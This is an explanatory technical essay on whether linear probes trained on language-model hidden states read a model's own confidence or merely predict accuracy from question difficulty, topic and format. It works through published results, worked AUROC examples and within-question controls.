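# Do confidence probes read a language model's credence or only predict its accuracy?

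## What is a confidence probe, and what might it be reading?

A confidence probe is a small classifier that takes numbers a language model computes while processing a question and estimates the probability that the model's answer is right. Researchers build such probes partly because a warning that takes little computation and flags answers that are probably wrong would help anyone who relies on the model. The probes are also of scientific interest because they use the model's internal computations, so a probe that works may have found a degree of confidence that the model holds in its answers.

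A probe can predict a model's accuracy without reading its credence. Similarly, a teacher who has seen a pupil's marks can predict that the pupil will do badly in history and well in chemistry without knowing how sure the pupil feels about any given answer. A probe might predict accuracy in this way, or it might detect something like the model's own sense of being sure.

### From hidden state to probability

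A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It has a stack of layers, each of which takes one vector per token, adds to it and passes the result on. The vector at one token and one layer is a *hidden state*, and the running vector that the layers add to is the *residual stream*. In LLaMA-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, a hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025, *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*). No one assigns these numbers a meaning in advance, but together they carry information about the text so far and about what the model is likely to produce next.

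A *linear probe* turns this vector h into a probability with the formula

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probe multiplies each number in h by its own weight, adds the products and a constant b, and maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this form, with a separate probe for every layer. The result is the *decoded confidence*, a term that does not imply that the model itself holds any confidence.

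To train the probe, a researcher needs pairs of hidden states and labels. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, ran models on trivia questions and stored the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model began to answer. They then let the model answer and labelled each answer 1 if it matched the reference and 0 if it did not. The researcher then usually chooses the w and b that minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is the label; this loss is large when the probe puts a high probability on the wrong label. Finally, the researcher tests the probe on questions not used in the fitting. The language model stays fixed throughout.

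Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used an even simpler method. They averaged the hidden states for the questions the model got right, did the same for the questions it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as w. A new question's score is the position of its hidden state along w, measured from the midpoint between the averages. These scores rank questions but don't give probabilities, which was enough to test whether a single direction separates the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong.

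Researchers also choose where to read. They can apply a probe at the end of the question, to predict whether the model's answer will be correct, or at the end of the answer, to estimate whether it is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, reads at the final token of the answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes an older, closely related method that trains models to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. This method adds an extra output to the network and trains the whole model along with it, so it is not a probe in the sense used here. Its training could create a signal that the original model lacked, whereas a probe on a frozen model can only pick up what is already there.

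This procedure doesn't measure the model's own confidence. The label y depends only on how the answer compares with a reference list, and the probe is fitted to whatever in h predicts y. If the model's confidence correlates with being right, the probe may find it, but it may just as well find something else that correlates with being right.

### "My answer is right" and "this statement is true"

The probes described so far are *correctness probes*, which predict whether the model's own answer is right. A *truth probe* separates true statements from false ones, whoever made them. It is trained on complete sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", an example from *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026). *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early case from 2023, in which Azaria and Mitchell trained a neural network to use a model's internal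 representations to classify statements as true or false.

A truth probe and a correctness probe can give different results when someone other than the model supplies the statement. If a capable model is given the statement "Paris is in Japan", a good truth probe returns a low number. If the same model is asked which country Paris is in, a good correctness probe returns a high number, because the model will answer correctly. The two probes test the same proposition only when the statement is the model's own answer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) studies this case. It trained truth probes on factual statements, and the probes helped to filter false answers out of a set that a model had produced.

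A correctness probe trained on ordinary questions can improve its predictions much more by detecting the topic than a truth probe trained on balanced pairs can, since models are better at some subjects than others. The truth probe gains nothing from detecting the topic because both statements in a pair, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", share it.

### Credence and the ways of measuring confidence

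A *credence* is an agent's degree of confidence in a proposition, such as 0.9 that it will rain tomorrow. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe credences as mental states that, together with what an agent wants, explain what the agent does. It is a separate question whether a language model could meet that description, and by what criteria. Each measure below produces a number that people are tempted to call the model's confidence, but it can do so even if the model has no credence.

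*Log-probability confidence* is calculated from the probabilities that a model gave to the tokens of its answer. Keeling and Street use the question of who directed the film *Fight Club*. If a model answers "David Fincher", giving 0.9 to "David" and then 0.95 to "Fincher", the product is 0.855 (in practice one adds logarithms, since products over long answers become tiny). But the model spreads probability over wordings as well as facts, so a low value may only mean that "Fincher" alone was also a likely reply. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single digit from 1 to 4.

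*Verbal confidence* is what the model states when someone asks how sure it is. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, gave each model its own earlier answer and asked it to pick one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Kadavath and colleagues introduced *P(True)*. The prompt contains the question and the model's proposed answer, and asks whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false; P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). Like verbal confidence, P(True) involves asking the model about its answer, but the number comes from the output probabilities. One can also ask the original question a hundred times with random sampling and count how often the model answers "David Fincher".

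AUROC and calibration measure different aspects of how good any such number is. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* is how closely the probabilities match the observed frequencies. If the scores are well calibrated, about 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are right. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which Kadavath and colleagues compute by sorting the predictions into ten bins and averaging the gap between probability and frequency. Halving every score from a well-calibrated probe would make it poorly calibrated but wouldn't change its AUROC, because the answers would stay in the same order.

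Calibration is a weaker reason to trust a probe than it seems, because fitting sets b so that the probe's average output on the training data equals the share of right answers. Some of the calibration therefore comes from the researcher's labels, regardless of what the hidden states contain.

### Two readings of the same number

On the *credence reading*, the probe decodes the model's own confidence variable, a quantity that is high when the model's processing strongly favours its answer and that later steps of the computation can use. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues lean towards this reading and suggest that their direction captures an implicit confidence axis. Part of their evidence is that some models replied "I don't know" although the prompt demanded an answer in a set format. The hidden states for those questions lay at the low end of the direction, lower than for questions that the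 model attempted and got wrong. A confidence variable would produce this pattern, but so would a detector of obscure questions, if obscure questions are the ones that draw an "I don't know".

The architecture also gives some support to the credence reading. The model has to turn its last hidden state into probabilities for the next token, so a measure of how much more probable one answer is than the alternatives must be computable from that state. This is roughly the kind of model-specific quantity a probe would have to read to measure credence. But a linear probe trained on correctness labels is not guaranteed to pick it out, especially at an earlier layer or before the answer has begun.

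On the *predictor reading*, the probe predicts accuracy from features that merely correlate with it and that an outside observer could use just as well. Kadavath and colleagues noted in 2022 that their trained models could be learning "how hard is this question in general?" rather than whether they themselves could answer it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own well-calibrated confidence probe, because the length of the reasoning, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem also predict the label. This reading is plausible because a hidden state has to represent the question if the model is to answer it. The state will therefore contain the question's topic and type, and a classifier with 4,096 weights will use them if they help.

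Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, put the disagreement into one line:

h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private.

Here z_public stands for features of the question that any model could extract, such as its subject area or the kinds of entity it mentions. z_private stands for internal states specific to this model, such as whether it retrieved a fact, and ⊕ means that the hidden state contains both. A probe that draws only on z_public fits the predictor reading. A probe that draws on z_private meets one requirement of the credence reading, but this isn't enough to establish it, because a trace of successful retrieval could be private to the model and predict accuracy very well without functioning as a confidence in anything the model goes on to do. Since a probe computes a weighted sum, it can draw on both components at once, so each reading could be partly right.

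The two interpretations still lead to different predictions. If the probe reads a credence, its output should differ between two equally hard questions when the model has a firm answer to only one. Its output should also be high when the model is sure of something false, because the model's credence is high there too. A probe that always gave low scores to the model's confident mistakes would be tracking something other than the model's confidence. If the probe only predicts accuracy, its output should depend on the type of question and how often the model gets that type right. An observer with the same information should predict accuracy about as well, and changing the decoded signal inside the model need not change how the model behaves.

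### A probe that detects only the topic

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right on topic A and 30 of 100 right on topic B. Suppose also that the probe uses only one number from the hidden state, which is 1 for topic A and 0 for topic B. The best fit is w ≈ 2.23 and b ≈ −0.85, so the probe outputs sigmoid(1.38) ≈ 0.8 for every question on topic A and sigmoid(−0.85) ≈ 0.3 for every question on topic B.

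This probe is perfectly calibrated, because 80 of the 100 answers with a score of 0.8 are right, and 30 of the 100 with a score of 0.3 are right. To compute the AUROC, we compare each of the 110 right answers with each of the 90 wrong ones, which makes 9,900 pairs.

| Right answer on | Wrong answer on | Number of pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 80 × 70 = 5,600 | the right answer |
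| A | A | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | tie |
| B | B | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | tie |
| B | A | 30 × 20 = 600 | the wrong answer |

Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (5,600 + 3,700/2) / 9,900 = 7,450 / 9,900 ≈ 0.75. Yet the probe does not read the model's confidence. It gives two answers on topic A the same score of 0.8 even if the model gave one a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.35.

Now suppose a second model does have a confidence variable. The variable has two settings and is unrelated to topic, and the model is right 80% of the time at the high setting and 30% at the low one. If 100 answers fall at each setting, a probe that reads this variable has the same perfect calibration and the same AUROC of 0.75 as the topic detector, so these two scores can't show which probe is which. Better scores wouldn't help either, because the topic detector would reach an AUROC of 0.95 if the first model got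 95 questions right on topic A and 5 on topic B. Measuring AUROC within a single topic does distinguish the probes, because the topic detector drops to 0.5 there while the confidence probe stays at 0.75.

Real data sets have the same problem. Seo and colleagues call it the domain shortcut, and found it in ParaRel, a set of factual questions on which LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy varies widely between domains. They gave the questions to a separate text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, too small to store much knowledge, and trained a classifier on its vectors to predict whether LLaMA would be right. This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.888 for one with access to LLaMA's own hidden states. So most of that performance can be achieved from the question alone, without looking inside LLaMA. The hidden-state classifier may have used different cues, but its high score is not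 evidence that it used anything beyond what the question provides.

### Tests that could separate the readings

Several experiments go beyond prediction scores, and on each of them the readings disagree.

- A control for difficulty compares right and wrong answers to equally hard questions, or two answers to the same question, as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does, so that topic and difficulty cannot tell them apart.
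- A comparison across models sets a *self-probe*, which predicts a model's correctness from its own hidden states, against an *external probe*, which predicts the same thing from the hidden states of another model.
- A test on *confident errors*, wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence by its own output measures, shows whether the decoded number stays high with the model's confidence or falls with its accuracy.
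- A causal intervention adds the decoded direction to the hidden states (*steering*), removes it (*ablation*) or swaps in its value from another run (*patching*), and then checks whether the model answers, declines or hedges differently.
- An evidence test gives the model a relevant document, a hint or a misleading claim, and checks whether the decoded number moves in the direction, and by roughly the amount, that a credence should.

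## How well do hidden states predict whether an answer is right?

Hidden states predict a model's accuracy well enough that several research groups think the model must hold some confidence in its answers. The quality of the predictions depends heavily on the subject of the questions and on where in the text the probe reads, and both effects give clues to what the probe detects.

### The first results

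Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question from a large trivia set, TriviaQA, using a model with 52 billion parameters. They then trained the model to predict the share of its answers that were right. On new TriviaQA questions, this P(IK) estimate separated the questions the model usually got right from the others with an AUROC of 0.864. With training on trivia alone, the AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.687 on Python programming, 0.624 on GSM8K (a set of school maths word problems) and 0.606 on story completion. Training on all of these tasks except GSM8K raised the GSM8K figure to 0.752. So some of what the model learned from trivia applied to other tasks, but the probabilities transferred badly. They were mostly too low on unfamiliar tasks, and for story completion they were low on nearly every question.

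In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argued that registering whether a sentence is true can help a model predict the next token. For example, a text that claims the sun orbits the Earth is likely to go on to call this an old misconception. They wrote 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, making most of the false ones by giving one item the property of another, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a small neural network on the language model's hidden states for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for LLaMA 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. The same kind of network reached only 54% with vectors from BERT, an older text encoder.

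The test topic was always new, so the network could not have succeeded by memorising facts about it. But *Truth is Universal* (2024) points out that the network was trained only on affirmative sentences and failed on negated ones, so it had learned something narrower than truth. Later linear classifiers trained on both kinds of sentence worked on new topics. These results show that hidden states carry information about facts, but they don't show how strongly a model favours its own answers.

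### A direction learned from trivia

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues studied that question more directly. In six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they used TriviaQA to find the direction that separates questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong, then tested it on other TriviaQA questions and five other datasets. Three of these each ask for one kind of fact: the country a city is in, the year a well-known person was born, or the country that won a given Olympic gold medal. The other two are simple sums and GSM8K.

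For comparison, they asked each model to state its percentage confidence that it could answer the question. They also used a separate OpenAI model to turn each question's text into a vector, and trained a classifier on these vectors to predict which trivia questions each model would get right. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the six models.

| Test questions | Direction in hidden states | Classifier on question text | Verbal confidence |
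|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The direction beat the text classifier for all six models on cities and birth years, and for five of the six on medals. But on TriviaQA itself, the text classifier did better for five of the six models, and a decision-tree version did better for all six, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.90. A classifier can therefore score high without access to the model's hidden states, as Seo and colleagues also found with ParaRel.

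Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude from the other sets that hidden states contain information about the model's own competence that the question text lacks. This is plausible, but their comparison also changes the fitting method. Logistic regression and decision trees can fit the training questions, which are trivia, more closely than a difference between two averages can, and so may transfer worse to other kinds of questions.

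Verbal confidence usually predicted correctness much less well than the direction did. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC of verbal confidence stayed within 0.002 of 0.5 on all four factual sets, which would happen if the model gave nearly the same percentage every time. The clearest exception was Llama 3.3 70B on simple sums, where the stated percentages reached an AUROC of 0.913 and the direction only 0.835. Percentages that barely vary are easy to beat, so this comparison alone isn't enough to justify trusting the probe over the model's stated confidence.

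On trivia, the probe's AUROC was poor in the early layers, then rose and levelled off around the middle of the network. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, 44 of 64 in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The probe therefore seems to rely on something the model computes from the words, such as which person or city the question is about. But a confidence variable and an estimate of how famous that person or city is would both take several layers to compute, so this pattern doesn't show which of them the probe reads.

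The low scores for "I don't know" replies are weaker evidence of confidence than they appear, because these replies counted as wrong answers in the training data and so helped set the low end of the direction. The highest scores are ambiguous too. For Mistral 7B, the right answers with the highest scores include the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and one high-scoring wrong answer put A. A. Milne's birth in 1892 instead of 1882. The model may have been confident in these answers, but all three people are famous, and an observer who knew only that would have expected the model to answer well.

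### What transfer between datasets rules out

The questions about cities differ only in the city's name, so a topic detector would score about 0.5 on them. The trivia direction scored 0.73 to 0.88, which is good evidence that it is neither a topic detector nor an artifact of TriviaQA.

This doesn't rule out general cues to difficulty. Suppose the direction measured how often a name appears in ordinary text. It would help with trivia, and it would rank Barcelona above the small English town of Hungerford and Einstein above an obscure wrestler. None of this would be specific to one model, since most models know more about famous things. That cue would be useless on GSM8K, where the names belong to invented people, and the direction scored only 0.50 to 0.60 there. Simple arithmetic would need a different cue, but an outside observer can also see that 5 plus 2 is easier than 531 times 955.

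The credence reading can also explain the failure on GSM8K. The examples in the prompt gave only the final number, so the models had to answer without writing steps, and they got between 11% and 44% of the problems right. A model that hasn't worked out an answer may not yet have any confidence in one. But then the direction would at best measure confidence in recalled facts, since a general confidence variable should also reflect that the model is unlikely to succeed.

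Hidden states carry some information about success on GSM8K. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted a direction to GSM8K itself, it predicted success there with 65% to 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for the trivia direction. The directions learned from the smaller datasets were mostly close to perpendicular to one another, and the researchers take this as a sign that some of them capture cues specific to one dataset. They also found that 160 labelled trivia questions were enough for robust results, which they see as evidence for a clear linear representation of correctness, although a strong cue to question difficulty would take just as few examples to learn.

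### Reading before and after the answer

A probe's position limits what it could be measuring. At the end of the question, the hidden state can reflect the question and whatever the model has already retrieved in preparing its first token. With random sampling, the model may answer "David Fincher" in one run and give another director in the next, but the state before the answer is the same in both runs. A probe at that point must therefore give both answers the same score, and at best it can predict the share of runs that will be right. That score could represent confidence that the model will succeed, but not confidence in a particular answer.

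While the model is answering, its hidden state also reflects the tokens chosen so far, including any unlucky ones. After the last token, it can reflect how well the whole answer fits the question. By then the model has a definite answer to be confident in, and an outside forecaster also gains cues from that answer.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* compares the two ends of this process in five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Its probes read the hidden state just after a prompt that asked the model for its confidence, once before the solution and once after it. The later probes were better calibrated through most of the network. The best probes also beat the confidence that the models stated:

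| Type of question | Gain in AUROC before the solution | Gain in AUROC after the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Logic | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Maths | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Unlike the verbal estimates, the probes had the advantage of being trained on correctness labels. Their gains therefore don't measure how much confidence the models held but failed to state.

Writing a question partway through a solution can also make a model's hidden states more informative. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, paused models partway through a maths solution and had them write a question about it. A probe that combined the hidden states before and after the question predicted the eventual success rate better than a probe on either state alone, even though nobody had answered the question yet. The combined probe's Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome,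 was 0.157 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.121 for one with 14 billion. Lower is better, but the difference may partly reflect the larger model's higher success rate, because even a constant forecast can get a low Brier score when nearly every answer is right.

### Probes on reasoning models

Before a model starts answering a maths question, a probe trained on maths can predict whether the answer will be right. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on hidden states at the end of the prompt and reached an AUROC of 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged over three maths sets. A classifier using only the question's words reached 0.64, and question length alone gave 0.61.

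The linear probe predicted correctness less well when the model reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. One likely reason is that at high effort, more of the outcome depends on text the model has yet to write. But a small neural network reached 0.76 from the hidden states at high effort, so they still held information that the linear probe missed, and the unwritten text can't be the whole explanation.

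*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* probes hidden states after reasoning has begun, in a model that passes them through the same layers several times. After 48 tokens of reasoning, in responses that had not yet stated an answer, a probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. The sample included only 45 wrong answers, and the AUROC fell to 0.523 when the labels came from the first final answer in each response.

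*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies the intermediate answers of reasoning models, which often work out an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and try again. The researchers split the reasoning at these words, had another model label each intermediate answer as right or wrong, and trained a probe on the last hidden state of each stretch. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.84 on three maths sets and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The probe trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, did nearly as well on GSM8K (0.83) but reached only 0.63 on the logic puzzles. A probe trained on the logic puzzles ranked answers to problems from AIME, a harder maths competition, about as well as a probe trained on AIME, but its probabilities were off by 0.31 on average.

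Zhang and colleagues could also predict whether an intermediate answer would be right before the model had written it. Their probe was about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a stretch of reasoning and about 74% accurate near the end, compared with a peak of 79%. When they stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe's output passed 0.85, R1-Distill-Llama-8B used about 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy hardly changed (88.2% instead of 88.6%). An equally accurate outside forecaster would reduce token use just as much.

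Their largest model had 70 billion parameters, as did the largest that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested. Zhang and colleagues found that probes tend to work better on larger models, and P(IK) also transferred better as models grew. But Llama 3.3 70B, which had the best AUROC of the six models on trivia and medals, had the second-worst on birth years. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to frontier systems or to mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each token. Outsiders can't read the hidden states of proprietary models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so *Future Confidence Distillation* reports only stated confidence for those two.

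The highest AUROC that Zhang and colleagues report, above 0.9, is for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME. The test data contained 104 intermediate answers to only 25 problems, and answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. If the model gets nearly every attempt at an easy problem right and nearly every attempt at a hard one wrong, a probe that detects only problem difficulty will rank the 104 answers well, even if it can't tell a right attempt from a wrong one at the same problem. According to *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), most reported successes in predicting the results of reasoning, including those above 0.9, have no control for problem difficulty.

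## Is the probe only reading how hard the question is?

Besides topic and fame, a question's format and length can help predict whether a language model will answer it correctly. A model that guesses has an even chance of being right on a yes-or-no question and almost none on an open question. Longer questions tend to take more steps to answer. A probe can use any of these cues.

Even mistakes in the answer key can raise a probe's score. Seo and colleagues point out that ParaRel includes the question "What field does Daniel Bernoulli work in?" and accepts only physics, although Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. If many questions about people's fields have this fault, a probe that has learned only this fact about the answer key can raise its score by predicting failure for all of them.

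Accuracy also depends on the form of the answer. On Mintaka, a set of questions on subjects such as films, sports and history, LLaMA-3-8B got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of those with a numerical answer. The model tends to get questions such as "How old is Barack Obama?" wrong because the answer depends on the date.

### Subtracting what the question gives away

It would be hard to find and remove every such cue by hand, so Seo and colleagues estimate their total effect with a measure called the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). They train a small neural network to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B is right from its hidden state at the start of the answer, and another network of the same design to predict this from the vectors of sBERT, the small text encoder that did so well on ParaRel. The second network's AUROC is the AQE, and subtraction gives an estimate of what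 LLaMA's own state adds:

model-side contribution ≈ AUROC from LLaMA's hidden states − AUROC from sBERT's vectors.

The method assumes that sBERT detects the same topics and question types as LLaMA but stores almost no knowledge. An encoder with so little knowledge can't easily distinguish a famous wrestler from an obscure one, so the method would count the benefit of detecting fame as part of LLaMA's contribution, even though any other large model could detect it too.

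Across six datasets, the AQE ranged from 0.667 to 0.826, so a classifier could do much better than chance on all of them from the question alone. Seo and colleagues then made some of the cues useless, either by removing certain types of question or by testing on domains that the classifiers had not seen in training. The AUROCs before and after these changes were:

| Dataset | Change | Question text only (AQE) | LLaMA's hidden states |
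|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | New domains | 0.826 → 0.576 | 0.888 → 0.703 |
| HotpotQA | No two-option questions | 0.684 → 0.554 | 0.806 → 0.732 |
| Mintaka | No yes-or-no or numerical questions, new domains | 0.667 → 0.616 | 0.771 → 0.728 |
| Explain (longer answers) | New domains | 0.694 → 0.619 | 0.847 → 0.686 |

The hidden-state classifiers lost a lot of their accuracy, but they still predicted better than the question text alone. Their lead grew from 0.06 to 0.13 on ParaRel and shrank from 0.15 to 0.07 on Explain. Shortcuts may not explain all of the losses, since a network fitted to one set of domains may slightly misread a real confidence signal in another.

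Seo and colleagues also tried a simpler predictor. They told LLaMA to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On the original ParaRel questions, this average had an AUROC of only 0.692, compared with 0.888 for the hidden-state classifier. On the new domains it scored 0.731, higher than the classifier. It also did better on the changed versions of Mintaka and HotpotQA, though not on Explain. Much of the classifier's advantage on ParaRel therefore didn't carry over to new domains, while the measure of how strongly LLaMA favoured its top answers carried over well.

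*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) finds even less in the hidden states. Accuracy ranges from 62% to 20% across its question categories, and its strongest baseline can use the category. Hidden states improved predictions of correctness by only 2.4 percentage points over the best baseline, which is within the variation between test folds. The paper argues that a model must compute whether it will refuse a question, but need not represent whether its answer matches the world. This is a good reason not to expect perfect knowledge of correctness in the hidden states, but a weaker reason to doubt that they contain a credence, since an agent can be confident without access to the correct answer.

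### Difficult for whom?

A question can be hard for people, hard for language models in general, or hard for one model in particular. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared how hard people and individual models find about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a school maths competition. They measured difficulty for people with scores based on students' results, and difficulty for each model by sampling up to 50 answers per problem and calculating the share that were right.

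Linear probes on the hidden states at the end of the prompt predicted both how hard students find a problem and how often the model solves it. The probes' rankings of the problems had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's success rate, where 1 would mean the same order. A classifier that used only the words of the problem reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty and 0.25 to 0.47 for the model's success rate. So the probes predicted human difficulty better, but their advantage over the classifier was larger for the model's success rate.

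For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's estimate of model difficulty also predicted the model's failures better than the students' results did. As the model's reasoning effort rose from low to high, the correlation between this estimate and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. The probe must therefore use something other than what makes a problem hard for students. But the same problems could be hard for many language models, and only a comparison with other models could show that the difficulty is specific to GPT-OSS-20B.

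A model that represents its own chance of success on a question arguably already has a kind of confidence. If a student's estimate of her chance of solving a problem rose and fell with her actual success rate, we would call that estimate her confidence. For a question with a single short answer, the model's success rate is also the probability it gives to the right answer.

A model's success rate can be very different from its confidence in its answer. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 95 of 100 runs. Its success rate is at most 5%, so the question is very hard for it, yet its output probabilities strongly favour Sydney. Success rate and confidence agree only when the model's preferred answer is usually right. Anyone can measure the success rate by running the model many times, but it would be a credence only if the model itself held an estimate of it and used that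 estimate in some way.

### Two answers to the same question

Comparing the probe's scores for different answers to the same question holds every kind of difficulty constant. A researcher samples several answers to each question, keeps the questions that received both right and wrong answers, and checks how often the probe scores the right answer higher. The topic, the subject's fame, the question's length and any faults in the answer key are then the same for both answers.

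*It's the Problem, Not the Path* shows how this comparison relates to the usual AUROC, which pools the answers to all questions:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions.

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs whose two answers are to the same question. A predictor that sees only the question gives both answers in such a pair the same score, so its AUROC within questions is 0.5. If researchers collect only one answer per question, λ is 0, and they can't tell from even a very high pooled AUROC whether the probe can distinguish right answers from wrong ones to the same question.

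*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. An agent solved one task in nine of ten runs and the other in one of ten. A predictor that gives each run its task's overall failure rate has a pooled AUROC of 0.90, although it can't distinguish any two runs of the same task. The 20 runs form 100 pairs of one successful and one failed run. The predictor orders 81 pairs correctly and one incorrectly, and it ties on the 18 pairs in which both runs belong to the same task. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 18 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.90.

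Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied real collections of agent runs in which fewer than 0.1% of the pairs of runs came from the same task. A predictor based only on task difficulty reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945. Early in a run, hidden-state probes and other monitors barely distinguished attempts that would fail from attempts at the same task that would succeed, though they improved later in the run.

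*It's the Problem, Not the Path* applies the same test to a probe on mathematical reasoning, using 128 problems with 256 solutions each from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. After only four tokens of a solution, the probe predicted whether it would succeed with a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the published 0.84 that the study was meant to reproduce. When solutions were compared only with others to the same problem, the AUROC was 0.496 (95% confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527), based on the 22 problems with enough right and wrong solutions to compare.

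Two attempts at the same problem can differ only a little in their first four tokens, but the probe did no better within problems at any of ten positions up to token 512. Its pooled AUROC fell from 0.849 after four tokens to about 0.55 from token 32 onwards. The study concludes that the probe was mostly picking up information about the problem left over from the prompt.

After these results were known, the study added an analysis that did find a small signal within problems. It subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training the probe, which then reached an AUROC of 0.556 at token 32. Most of the signal came from three problems on which the model rarely failed. In two of them, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning.

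Difficulty alone can produce scores as high as those in many probe papers. Across 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, the results of other attempts at the same problem predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* predicts that the high AUROCs of Zhang and colleagues would shrink under its controls for difficulty, but it did not test this. Those probes read hidden states at intermediate answers, where a model has something definite to be confident in, so a null result in the first 512 tokens can't settle whether the prediction is right.

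The study's other test is less informative because its test set contained only 17 problems. The researcher gave a classifier the level, topic and text features of each problem, then added fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens of two small models' reasoning, including token uncertainty and the geometry of the hidden states. The analysis was fixed in advance, which rules out picking a favourable one afterwards. With the added measurements, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85. The confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.054 to 0.167, so a moderate improvement remains possible.

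### Should a credence depend on difficulty?

A rational agent should be less confident about harder questions. So if a language model has credences, a probe that reads them will give lower scores to harder questions, and controlling for difficulty will remove some of the credence signal along with the confound.

In an extreme case, controlling for difficulty removes all of a credence probe's predictive advantage. Suppose a model is right on 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, and before it answers it holds credences of exactly 0.9 and 0.3. A probe that reads these credences perfectly adds nothing to a baseline that includes which questions are hard. It also scores 0.5 when tested across repeated attempts at the same question, because the credence is the same before every attempt. A probe that detects only difficulty would get the same results.

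In this case the test can't count against the credence reading; it can only fail to support it.

How much credence a control removes depends on what it holds constant. Correcting a faulty answer key removes none, because a model's confidence that Bernoulli worked in mathematics shouldn't depend on which answers the key accepts. Controlling for topic or length removes some real credence if the model is rightly less sure on certain topics. AQE has this problem because it attributes everything that sBERT and LLaMA's hidden states can both predict to the question, then subtracts it. The most severe control is the success rate of the model's other attempts, because a well-calibrated model's credence before it starts should equal that rate. So a probe that predicts no better than that rate may still be reading a credence.

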